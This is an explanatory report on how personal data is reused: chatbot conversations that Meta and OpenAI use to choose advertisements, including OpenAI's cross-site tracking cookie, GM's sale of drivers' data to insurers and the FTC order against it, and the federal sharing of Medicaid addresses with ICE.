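Neither approach protects bystanders, because the account owner decides in both. A developer can protect them only by removing names, faces and sensitive details before training. Masking names protected the published interviews poorly, since anyone could study the rest of the text. It should work better for training data, because an attacker would first have to extract the passage from the model. Microsoft's policy suggests that removing such details from chats is practical on a large scale, though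 outsiders can't check how thoroughly the company does it.

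## Using chats to choose advertisements

A user who has stopped a company from training on her chats may still see advertisements based on those chats. Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to pick advertisements and posts in December 2025, and OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. Neither company has to sell a conversation or change a model to choose advertisements this way.

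### Conversations with Meta AI

Meta's change lets it use typed and spoken conversations with Meta AI, which more than a billion people use every month, to choose the content and advertisements it shows them. Meta began notifying users on 7 October, and the change took effect on 16 December (Meta, 2025). In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking may see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or advertisements for boots. The chats add to older signals such as posts, likes and followed pages (PPC Land, *Meta plans to use AI chat data for ad targeting starting December*, 2025).

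According to *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025), Facebook's revised privacy policy covers what users type to the AI, its answers, the actions users ask for and the feedback they give. The policy also covers what other people tell the AI about a user. The brother of the teacher with multiple sclerosis could therefore add to Meta's records about her by asking its AI how to support her.

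Meta says it doesn't use conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show people advertisements. Debt, divorce and looking for a new job are not on that list. The announcement makes this promise only for advertisements, not for recommended posts and groups. Facebook could keep the promise and still suggest a multiple sclerosis support group to the teacher after she asked Meta AI about her diagnosis. A colleague who glanced at her phone would learn as much from that suggestion as from a drug advertisement.

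Meta introduced the change in "most regions" and didn't explain the exceptions. *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (Zoltan, 2026) lists them as the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Data protection law is the most likely reason. In the EU, Meta is bound by the 2023 ruling on legitimate interest and personalised advertising, and people there and in the UK have an unconditional right to object to the use of their data for direct marketing. South Korea's privacy regulator fined Meta in 2024 for using details such as people's religion and political views in advertising without proper consent.

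Users elsewhere cannot turn off the use of their chats for advertising. They can adjust the ads they see through Meta's Ads Preferences. They can also leave WhatsApp out of Accounts Center, the tool that links a person's Meta accounts, so that chats with Meta AI on WhatsApp don't affect Facebook and Instagram. The only other option is to avoid Meta AI.

### What OpenAI shares and what it infers

ChatGPT shows advertisements below its answers to adults on the Free plan and Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States. Zoltan reports that the advertisements had reached 89 countries by late October 2026. OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) to keep conversations private from advertisers and never to sell them users' data.

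Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of views and clicks. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says that advertisers never get users' chats, memories, names, email addresses or IP addresses. However, an advertiser does see any messages that a user sends it through its advertisement.

To choose advertisements, OpenAI identifies what the current conversation is about and what the user is trying to do. If the user has ad personalisation on, it may also draw on past chats, saved memories and earlier reactions to advertisements, and it keeps a list of topics that the user can view and delete. It estimates whether someone is under 18 partly from the times of day they use ChatGPT and the subjects they discuss. But in its *US privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI denies processing sensitive data to infer characteristics about people.

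### From a sentence to an advertisement

Suppose the teacher opens a new chat and asks which stool is comfortable enough to teach from all morning. OpenAI hasn't published the design of its advertising system, but it describes the main steps on its help pages.

1. The system assesses the topic and purpose of the conversation, along with her general location and language. OpenAI doesn't place advertisements near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics, so the system must also recognise those. A question about stools would probably pass.
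2. It compares the conversation with the available advertisements. The guide for advertisers, also called *Ads in ChatGPT*, explains that the system considers each advertisement's text and landing page. It also considers "context hints", in which the advertiser describes the conversations where its product might be relevant. A furniture shop could write "people who find it hard to stand all day".
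3. It ranks the advertisements that fit. When the test began, OpenAI planned to put the most relevant one first, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Its help page now gives relevance and the advertisers' bids as factors.
4. It shows the winner and records whether she hides or clicks it. If personalisation is on, her reaction can influence which advertisements she sees next.

In auctions where advertisers pay per click, the company usually estimates its income from showing an advertisement once as the bid multiplied by the chance of a click. A $4 bid with a 1% chance is worth 4 cents and a $3 bid with a 2% chance is worth 6 cents, so the lower bid wins. OpenAI doesn't publish its formula, but the example shows why a company that never sells data still profits from understanding its users, since better guesses about what they need make clicks more likely.

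The advertiser can learn something about the teacher too, although OpenAI has told it nothing about her. Advertisers may add a fixed tag to an advertisement's link to see which campaign brought a visitor to their site. If the shop used one tag only for the campaign aimed at people who find standing hard, it could guess that everyone who arrived with that tag finds standing hard. If the teacher ordered a stool, the shop would also have her name and address. The guess would sometimes be wrong, because OpenAI treats the hints as guidance and doesn't guarantee where an advertisement will appear. OpenAI has also promised safeguards against very narrow targeting, but hasn't explained what counts as too narrow.

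Excluding health conversations has the same weakness. The teacher asks about a stool because of her illness, but her question doesn't mention it. Language models are good at making this kind of connection, as the experiments on Reddit users' posts showed. OpenAI and Meta haven't published how often their exclusions fail, and nobody outside the companies appears to have tested them on a large scale.

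### Visits to other websites

Companies that advertise in ChatGPT can install OpenAI's code on their own sites to count the sales that follow. OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement* describes the usual method, which is to add an identifier to the link when someone clicks an advertisement and look for the same identifier when that person buys. In September 2026 a researcher found that OpenAI could also recognise ChatGPT users who hadn't clicked anything.

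Buchodi (2026), in *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*, used an Android phone to trace how OpenAI can link a person's visits to other websites to their ChatGPT account. When a person uses ChatGPT, the browser creates a random identifier, and OpenAI's server signs a token that ties it to the person's account. The browser passes the token to OpenAI's advertising server, which stores the identifier in a one-year cookie called `__obi`. If the person later visits an advertiser's site, the page requests OpenAI's code, and the browser attaches the cookie to the request. The browser blocked OpenAI's other cookies on these visits, but OpenAI had configured this one to work across sites.

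Twelve commercial sites, including Wayfair, HelloFresh and Coursera, sent OpenAI the same identifier from Buchodi's phone. Buchodi also examined several months of traffic from 936 advertisers' installations of the code and found that OpenAI received the addresses of pages people visited, including pages about a medical condition, a debt service and a form for starting a lawsuit. The code skips form fields for diagnoses and medical history, but a page's address can reveal the same information. In a separate test of telehealth sites, Zoltan found that the code sent OpenAI the full address of a page about erectile dysfunction.

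The code can also collect email addresses and phone numbers from the advertiser's page and send them as hashes, which OpenAI could match to its own users. OpenAI calls this automatic advanced matching. It switched the feature on for new installations in August 2026 and for existing ones on 17 August, unless the advertiser opted out, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT advertisers face 10 days to opt out of automatic advanced matching* (2026). Buchodi found it enabled in 638 of the 881 installations whose setting was known, including those of every credit and lending company.

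Buchodi found that OpenAI can link a website visit to an account, but didn't see its servers do so, a limit that Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Users Could Be Tracked Across Websites Through OpenAI's New Ad Cookie* (2026) also stresses. OpenAI's developer guide, *Measurement Pixel*, makes it more likely that the company does make the link. Some advertisers can get a count of people who saw an advertisement, didn't click it and bought something within a day. Those buyers arrive without a click code, so OpenAI must either recognise them in some other way or estimate their number. The cookie would be enough to recognise them, but so would a hashed email address.

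Safari blocks this kind of cookie, Buchodi didn't test Chrome on computers, and only about one ChatGPT session in five produced the token. But the method also worked for people who weren't logged in, giving them a lasting identifier for their device instead of their account.

On 14 September, Buchodi asked OpenAI why it classed the cookie as an analytics cookie and whether someone who accepted analytics but refused marketing would still get it. OpenAI's support team said it would share the observations internally but answered neither question. A later copy of OpenAI's *Cookie policy* doesn't list the cookie. OpenAI may have stopped setting it or only stopped listing it.

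OpenAI tells developers that it doesn't currently use data from the code to personalise what individual users see. If that is right, the teacher's visits to a site about multiple sclerosis would help to measure advertisements but not to choose which ones she sees. This could change, though. OpenAI has already built a setting that lets advertisers exclude events from future personalisation, and the setting is off by default.

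Shops that ask visitors for consent may also misunderstand what OpenAI's code does. Setting its consent option to "false" stops it from reporting what visitors do, but the browser has already sent the cookie with its request for the code. *You installed OpenAI's tracker yourself* (Schipper, 2026) shows that a developer can avoid this by not loading the code until the visitor agrees. Schipper also reports that some programmers were unconcerned by the discovery because Facebook and Google have tracked people this way for over a decade. That is true, but few people have told either company as much in their own words as they have told ChatGPT.

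### Why refusing training doesn't stop it

Choosing an advertisement uses chats while the service is running rather than for training, so opting out of training doesn't affect it. OpenAI therefore offers separate settings for each use, and no single setting covers every use.

| What the ChatGPT user does | What it stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses training | Use of her chats to train models | Advertisements chosen from her chats |
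| Turns off ad personalisation | Use of past chats, memories and ad history | Advertisements chosen from the current chat |
| Turns off "Marketing Privacy" | Sharing of data with other companies to promote OpenAI elsewhere | Advertisements in ChatGPT |
| Uses Temporary Chat | Training and advertisements for that chat | Both, in her other chats |
| Pays for Plus, or accepts lower limits on the Free plan | Advertisements in ChatGPT | Training, unless she refuses it |

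The "Marketing Privacy" setting covers OpenAI's own promotion on sites such as Instagram. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default* reports that OpenAI shares cookie identifiers and email addresses for this purpose. WIRED found the sharing switched on for two free accounts but not for paying users. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company doesn't share the content of chats.

A promise not to sell data doesn't cover these uses either, because advertisers pay OpenAI to show an advertisement and the conversation stays on OpenAI's servers. Under the reading of California law that the state applied to Sephora, the shop that installs OpenAI's code, rather than OpenAI, might be selling data, because it gives OpenAI information about its visitors and gets measurement in return. Whether this counts as a sale would depend on the contract. EMARKETER's *OpenAI expands user data sharing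 as ChatGPT ad ambitions grow* concludes that OpenAI's new privacy policy doesn't authorise selling data but lets more of it move between the company and its advertising partners. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026) describes the policy as somewhat at odds with the promise OpenAI made in January.

### What users expect

There is little evidence about whether users expect their chats to be used to choose advertisements, and nearly all of it comes from the companies. Meta asserted in its announcement that many people expect their interactions to make what they see more relevant, but gave no figures. In March 2026 OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that few people dismissed the advertisements, but didn't publish the numbers. A low dismissal rate shows that people tolerate the advertisements, but they may do so without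 knowing which of their old conversations helped to choose them.

OpenAI argued in a privacy suit in August 2026 that the plaintiff had accepted terms under which it may disclose prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). This doesn't contradict OpenAI's promise to keep chats private from advertisers, because a third party need not be an advertiser. But someone who had read only the promise would probably be surprised by the argument.

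### Free access and the critics' reply

OpenAI's main defence is that advertising pays for access. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, most people can't or won't pay $20 a month for Plus, and free users can avoid advertisements by giving up some messages and features. For many people, a labelled advertisement for grocery delivery is a minor drawback of a useful service. It is also less intrusive than the title leaks on other chatbots' sites, since the advertiser doesn't receive the user's words.

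Privacy groups object to the processing of conversations that is needed to choose advertisements. Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* (2024) warned that chat logs contain highly personal information, such as questions about health, which could make them valuable for targeting. OpenAI said at the time that it wasn't interested in putting advertisements in ChatGPT, but the charity advised readers not to rely on that. OpenAI announced them fourteen months later. Zoltan compares an advertisement based only on the current chat to a shop assistant who hears a question and points to a shelf. The comparison fails when personalisation is on, because earlier chats then also affect which advertisements appear.

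OpenAI's need for money explains why it shows advertisements better than it explains why it uses past chats to choose them. OpenAI launched advertisements without personalisation in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, so it can choose them from the current conversation alone, though perhaps for less money. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a prompt that lets people decline personalisation and still use the free service. Zoltan reports that personalisation is on by default where OpenAI already offers it. The teacher would have to find the setting in a menu and turn it off to keep her conversation about multiple sclerosis from influencing the advertisements beside her other chats.

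## Scoring drivers and locating patients from records kept for other purposes

Reusing personal data can lead to a higher insurance bill or a visit from an immigration officer, which a person can't ignore as they could a badly chosen advertisement. General Motors (GM) sold data from its customers' cars to companies that reported on the drivers to insurers, while the drivers thought they were getting feedback on their driving. The US government gave immigration officers addresses that patients had provided to get medical care through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes.

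### What GM told its drivers

Since 1996, GM has offered OnStar, a connected-car service that can call for help after a crash. GM gives many buyers a basic plan free for several years. Between 2016 and 2024, GM also enrolled millions of drivers in Smart Driver, an OnStar feature that tracked how they drove.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, GM presented Smart Driver as a kind of game in which drivers earned badges and kept up "streaks" of good driving. GM told them it might record their location, speed and hard braking "in order to provide you with your driving activity information". It also said the feature wasn't meant to assess whether they obeyed traffic laws. The sign-up screens didn't mention selling the data.

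Many drivers didn't know they had signed up. Buyers usually went through the sign-up screens at the dealership. One screen offered Smart Driver together with alerts about tyre pressure and oil changes, with a single button to accept both. The summary that followed listed the alerts but not Smart Driver. GM told dealers to describe Smart Driver as one of several notifications about the car's condition. Buyers who declined the OnStar terms saw a warning that this would switch off all services, including automatic crash response.

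GM's privacy statement mentioned insurers only in connection with customers who had chosen a policy priced on their driving or had authorised the insurer to request their data. The FTC argues that a reader would have expected GM to ask customers before sharing their data with insurers. According to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026), GM also stated in its privacy policy that it did not sell driving or location data.

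### What GM sold

One of GM's two in-car data-collection programs recorded the car's position every three seconds from the moment the driver switched on the ignition, along with its speed and direction. The program began with about 500,000 cars and eventually covered about nine million. By 2018, GM's internal documents described its main purpose as "data monetization". GM licensed the data to Wejo, a British company, and later to the consultancy Jacobs. With GM's approval, both companies licensed it to others for planning roads, analysing outdoor advertising and choosing sites for shops.

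From 2019 these records included a code that GM could link to the car's identification number, so a buyer could follow one car from trip to trip. In the records, the FTC found one car circling a hospital's parking garage. If the teacher with multiple sclerosis drove a GM car, a month of these records would show her home, her school and her visits to a specialist clinic.

GM's trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, warned in a 2020 court filing that four random times and places are enough to identify a person with 95% accuracy. The figure probably comes from a 2013 study of mobile phone records by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues, in which four points singled out 95% of 1.5 million users. As with Sweeney's birth dates, putting a name to a unique record still requires a second source. For a car, that source is easy to find because the car is usually parked overnight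 outside its owner's home.

The other program ran in the cars of people enrolled in Smart Driver. It recorded hard braking, hard acceleration, speeds over 80 miles per hour and whether the driver wore a seat belt, with the time and place of each event. GM sold these records with drivers' names and addresses to two consumer reporting agencies, which compile files on people for businesses such as lenders and insurers. Verisk began buying under a 2016 contract, and LexisNexis Risk Solutions under one from 2019. The agencies paid GM, reportedly about $20 million in total, so this was a sale in the ordinary sense as well as under California's broader definition.

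### From hard braking to a higher premium

The first calculation took place in the car, where software checked the readings for certain events, such as a speed above 80 miles per hour, and recorded each one. This check doesn't need machine learning. LexisNexis's reports were also simple, typically listing six months of events with the date and time of each.

California's attorney general found that both agencies had bought the data to develop a driver-rating product for insurers. In 2024 LexisNexis told the New York Times that it used driving data to produce a risk score, which insurers could use as one factor among many. Neither company appears to have published its formula. Insurers often set prices with ordinary statistical models and sometimes with machine learning, but the FTC's complaint doesn't mention machine learning.

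A score could be as simple as hard stops per 1,000 miles. A driver with 40 hard stops in 4,000 miles would score 10, and one with 40 in 10,000 miles would score 4. Without the mileage, the two would look the same. GM's contract with Verisk included mileage, but the FTC's partial list of what LexisNexis received doesn't include it.

The records could also mislead even when every entry was correct. Verisk and LexisNexis used the car's identification number to link events to a person, so a teenage son's speeding could appear on his mother's report. The record of a hard stop doesn't show whether the driver was looking at a phone or avoiding a child. A nurse who works nights would have more late-night trips on record than an office worker who drives less carefully. In a class action against GM, drivers allege that the data were inaccurate and misleading, according to a copy of their complaint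 published by the law firm CPM Legal. No court appears to have ruled on that claim.

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act gives drivers some protection. An insurer that refuses cover or charges more because of a consumer report must tell the customer, who can then see the report and dispute errors. Many drivers learned this way that their data had been sold. Disputing a report can remove a hard stop that never happened, but it helps much less when the insurer has misinterpreted a real one.

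The FTC says insurers denied or cancelled some drivers' cover and raised other drivers' premiums. Volvoikar (2026) gives the example of Temeika Clay, whose premium rose by 80% after GM shared 603 records of her driving. Some of that increase may have had other causes, since US car insurance prices rose by more than a fifth in the year to March 2024. Regulators don't appear to have published the number of drivers who paid more or the average increase.

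GM harmed the privacy of hundreds of thousands of Californians by selling their driving data. California's investigation found no increases in their insurance premiums, probably because state law bars insurers from using driving data to set rates.

### Road safety and fair prices

GM promoted Smart Driver as a way for drivers to improve their safety. There is also a reasonable argument for letting insurers see how people drive. Insurers otherwise rely heavily on facts such as age, address and, in most states, credit history, which a careful driver can't easily change. Basing prices on driving rewards careful drivers and gives others a reason to slow down.

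Pricing insurance by how people drive can encourage safer driving only if drivers know about it. GM's secret sales of driving data gave its customers no reason to drive better, because they didn't know their driving affected what they paid. Many American insurers monitor customers who agree to it, usually in return for a possible discount, so fairer pricing doesn't depend on secrecy. The safety argument is stronger for using the data to find faults in cars and plan safer roads, which rarely requires sending anyone's name outside the company.

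### What the FTC order forbids

The FTC finalised its settlement with GM in January 2026. The *Decision and Order* bars GM from giving driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years, even if a driver consents. GM neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

The rest of the order, which lasts 20 years, mostly concerns consent. GM must ask before it collects, uses or shares data about a person's driving or precise location. The request must be separate from the privacy policy, explain the purpose and identify the recipients. Unrelated features need separate consent, so GM can't combine consent for Smart Driver with consent for tyre alerts again. GM also can't make a service worse to punish a driver for refusing, unless the service needs the data to work. Drivers should therefore no longer have to accept tracking to get crash response.

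GM doesn't need consent to send data to emergency services, investigate faults or do safety research, but any research data it shares must be de-identified. Data linked to a vehicle identification number don't count as de-identified.

Within 180 days, GM must also delete the data it already holds, unless a driver agrees to let it keep the data or an exception applies. It must ask the companies that bought the data to delete their copies, and it can't sell to them again until they confirm that they received the request, though they don't have to confirm the deletion. Unlike the Everalbum order, the GM order doesn't require anyone to destroy a model. Verisk and LexisNexis weren't parties to it, so it wouldn't affect any rating formula they had built with the data.

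The order includes no fine, but GM has since agreed to pay settlements to the states. California announced a $12.75 million settlement in May 2026, subject to court approval. It was the attorney general's first case under the state's data minimisation rule, which limits keeping data and reusing them for another purpose. In October, GM agreed to pay $220 million to settle with 36 attorneys general (Nguyen, 2026, *Attorney General Rayfield Leads States in $220M Settlement With GM*). Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims* reports that the case covered nearly 10.3 million drivers. The $220 million is eleven times what GM reportedly earned from the two agencies, though GM also earned money from its location data.

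GM can still hand over driving data without consent in response to a lawful government request.

### Why Medicaid holds these addresses

States run Medicaid under federal rules and send their records to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency. Immigrants without legal status usually don't qualify for full coverage, but Medicaid can pay hospitals for treating them in an emergency, and some states use their own money to insure more of them. Medicaid files therefore contain addresses for many people whom Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which carries out deportations, wants to find.

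For years CMS refused to share patients' data for immigration enforcement. ICE also had a policy against using the data, dating from at least 2013, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part the PI* (2025). In June 2025 CMS began sharing the data for immigration enforcement. Twenty states sued, and two more joined later.

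| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 July 2025 | CMS agrees to give ICE access to records of more than 78 million people |
| 12 August 2025 | Judge Vince Chhabria blocks the sharing and use of the suing states' data for immigration enforcement |
| 29 December 2025 | He allows the sharing of basic details about people who are not in the country lawfully |
| 7 January 2026 | CMS sends ICE a file on millions of people, including some who are in the country legally |
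| 30 April 2026 | The government agrees to stop using the suing states' data for the time being |
| Late May 2026 | Chhabria pauses sharing for immigration enforcement |
| July 2026 | The government admits that CMS sent the January file again by mistake |
| 3 September 2026 | Chhabria rules that ICE can't have the data of people with valid visas |

The September ruling didn't settle the whole case. Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data* reports that Chhabria was also sceptical about letting ICE have the data of people with temporary permission to stay, either because they came to the United States as children and are protected under the DACA programme or because the government has judged their home countries unsafe to return to. He told the two sides to agree on the limits, but they don't appear to have announced an agreement.

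### The statute behind the sharing

The government relies mainly on an immigration law under which federal agencies' information on the identity and location of noncitizens "shall be made available" to the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE. It argues that people without legal status have little claim to keep their addresses from the department, because the law generally requires noncitizens to supply them anyway.

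The states replied that the right to ask for data doesn't give CMS the right to hand them over, and that several laws protect health records. Chhabria rejected both arguments as they applied to basic details. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) explains that the health-privacy rules and the Privacy Act, which governs federal agencies' records, both allow disclosure for law enforcement. The Privacy Act also protects only citizens and permanent residents.

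The order allows ICE to receive only a person's citizenship and immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number. If CMS can't separate these details from medical records or from other people's data, the order bars it from sharing them.

The states did better on a different argument. Federal agencies must give reasons when they change a policy that people have relied on, and Chhabria issued the August injunction because the agencies had given none. The agencies then issued new documents giving their reasons, and ICE concluded that the expectations of people without legal status deserved "little to no weight". Chhabria called the documents "hardly masterpieces" but accepted them, since the law lets agencies weigh such interests for themselves. He therefore ruled that the basic sharing was lawful without finding that the agencies had weighed it well.

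### More data than the judge allowed

The government's weakest point has been its compliance with the limits on what data ICE could receive. One file it shared, on refugees in Minnesota, included American citizens. The January file covered millions of people, although ICE was entitled to data only on people without lawful status.

The states asked how ICE decided who was in the country lawfully. Government lawyers replied that a green card, which gives permanent residence, didn't fully settle this because its holder could still lose the right to stay. The states objected that such a person is in the country lawfully until there is a final decision to the contrary. The Attorney General of California's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Enforce the Third Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) quotes the government's assurances in February and March that ICE had not put the data into the systems its officers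 use. ICE later promised to delete the data.

ICE had trouble deleting the January file. NHPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reports that after CMS sent the file a second time, ICE searched for copies and found that half a dozen users still had the original. An ICE official said the agency couldn't be sure it had found every version. ICE had also sent the data to Palantir, a data-analysis company, in a Microsoft Teams chat. Palantir said it had deleted the file on the government's instructions and doesn't use its customers' data for its own purposes.

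Chhabria had warned in April that the government would lose access to the data if it couldn't be careful. The Justice Department has meanwhile asked him to let ICE have data on more groups of noncitizens. The statute is a good argument against the claim that ICE is barred from having any Medicaid addresses, but it does not justify sending data that the judge had put off limits.

### A score for an address

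Palantir runs ELITE, an app that shows ICE agents the addresses of noncitizens the government may be able to deport. Fortune (2026), citing the news site 404 Media, reports that ELITE uses Medicaid data to map possible targets and gives a "confidence score" for each person's current address.

The score reportedly concerns only where someone lives. A high score doesn't mean that the government may deport that person or that they are dangerous. The formula doesn't appear to be public, and the reports don't establish that it uses machine learning. A fixed rule that favours recent addresses and those that appear in several databases could produce such a score, and so could a model trained on past visits.

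Whichever method ELITE uses, its scores are useful only if somebody has checked them against what agents find. If addresses with a score of 90% were right nine times out of ten, agents making 1,000 visits to them would go to about 100 homes where the person they wanted didn't live. If the scores were too optimistic, the number would be higher. Agents can treat a score as a lead to check or as an answer, as police can with face search results, and the people in the wrong homes bear the consequences.

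The immigration status in the file can also be wrong. Someone who enrolled in Medicaid as a noncitizen may have since become a citizen, and CMS's record may not show it. ICE said it could filter the data for people with a final deportation order, which would reduce this risk.

It isn't clear whether a Medicaid address from the suing states has ever led to an arrest. The government's assurances concerned data it received after the December order, and the states complained that its promise to delete data didn't cover earlier transfers. The injunction also doesn't protect people in states that didn't sue.

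### Staying away from care

People who fear that a clinic's records will reach ICE may stop going to the clinic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* describes sworn statements from 2025 in which Medicaid officials from four of the states and representatives of healthcare providers reported that this fear was leading immigrants to leave Medicaid and use less emergency and preventive care. They said providers and states were losing money as a result. Chhabria found that the states were likely to suffer irreparable harm.

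These witnesses were well placed to see what was happening, but they were on one side of a lawsuit, and their statements don't show how many people avoided care specifically because of the data sharing. Immigration arrests were in the news at the same time and could have been enough to keep people at home.

Earlier research suggests that fear of immigration consequences keeps some families from using public benefits. The economist Tara Watson found in 2014 that tougher federal immigration enforcement reduced Medicaid enrolment among the children of noncitizens, even when the children were citizens and entitled to it. In a 2018 Urban Institute survey, about one in seven adults in immigrant families said that they or a relative had avoided a public benefit that year for fear of harming their chances of a green card. Neither study measured the effect of sharing health records, which gives families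 a more direct reason to worry.

Limiting the sharing to people without legal status may not prevent this. A mother without papers may decide not to enrol her American son, because the form would include her address too. Families with legal status also have to trust that CMS will send only the right records, and the January file gives them good reason to doubt it. The states told Chhabria in March that they couldn't explain to residents whose data ICE was receiving.

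The government could reply that a person with no right to be in the country has no right to avoid enforcement by using a public service, but this doesn't address the concern about citizens and legal residents who lose care they are entitled to. ICE also has a practical problem, because patients who are afraid of how their records will be used may give an old address or none, which would leave both the hospitals and ELITE with worse data.
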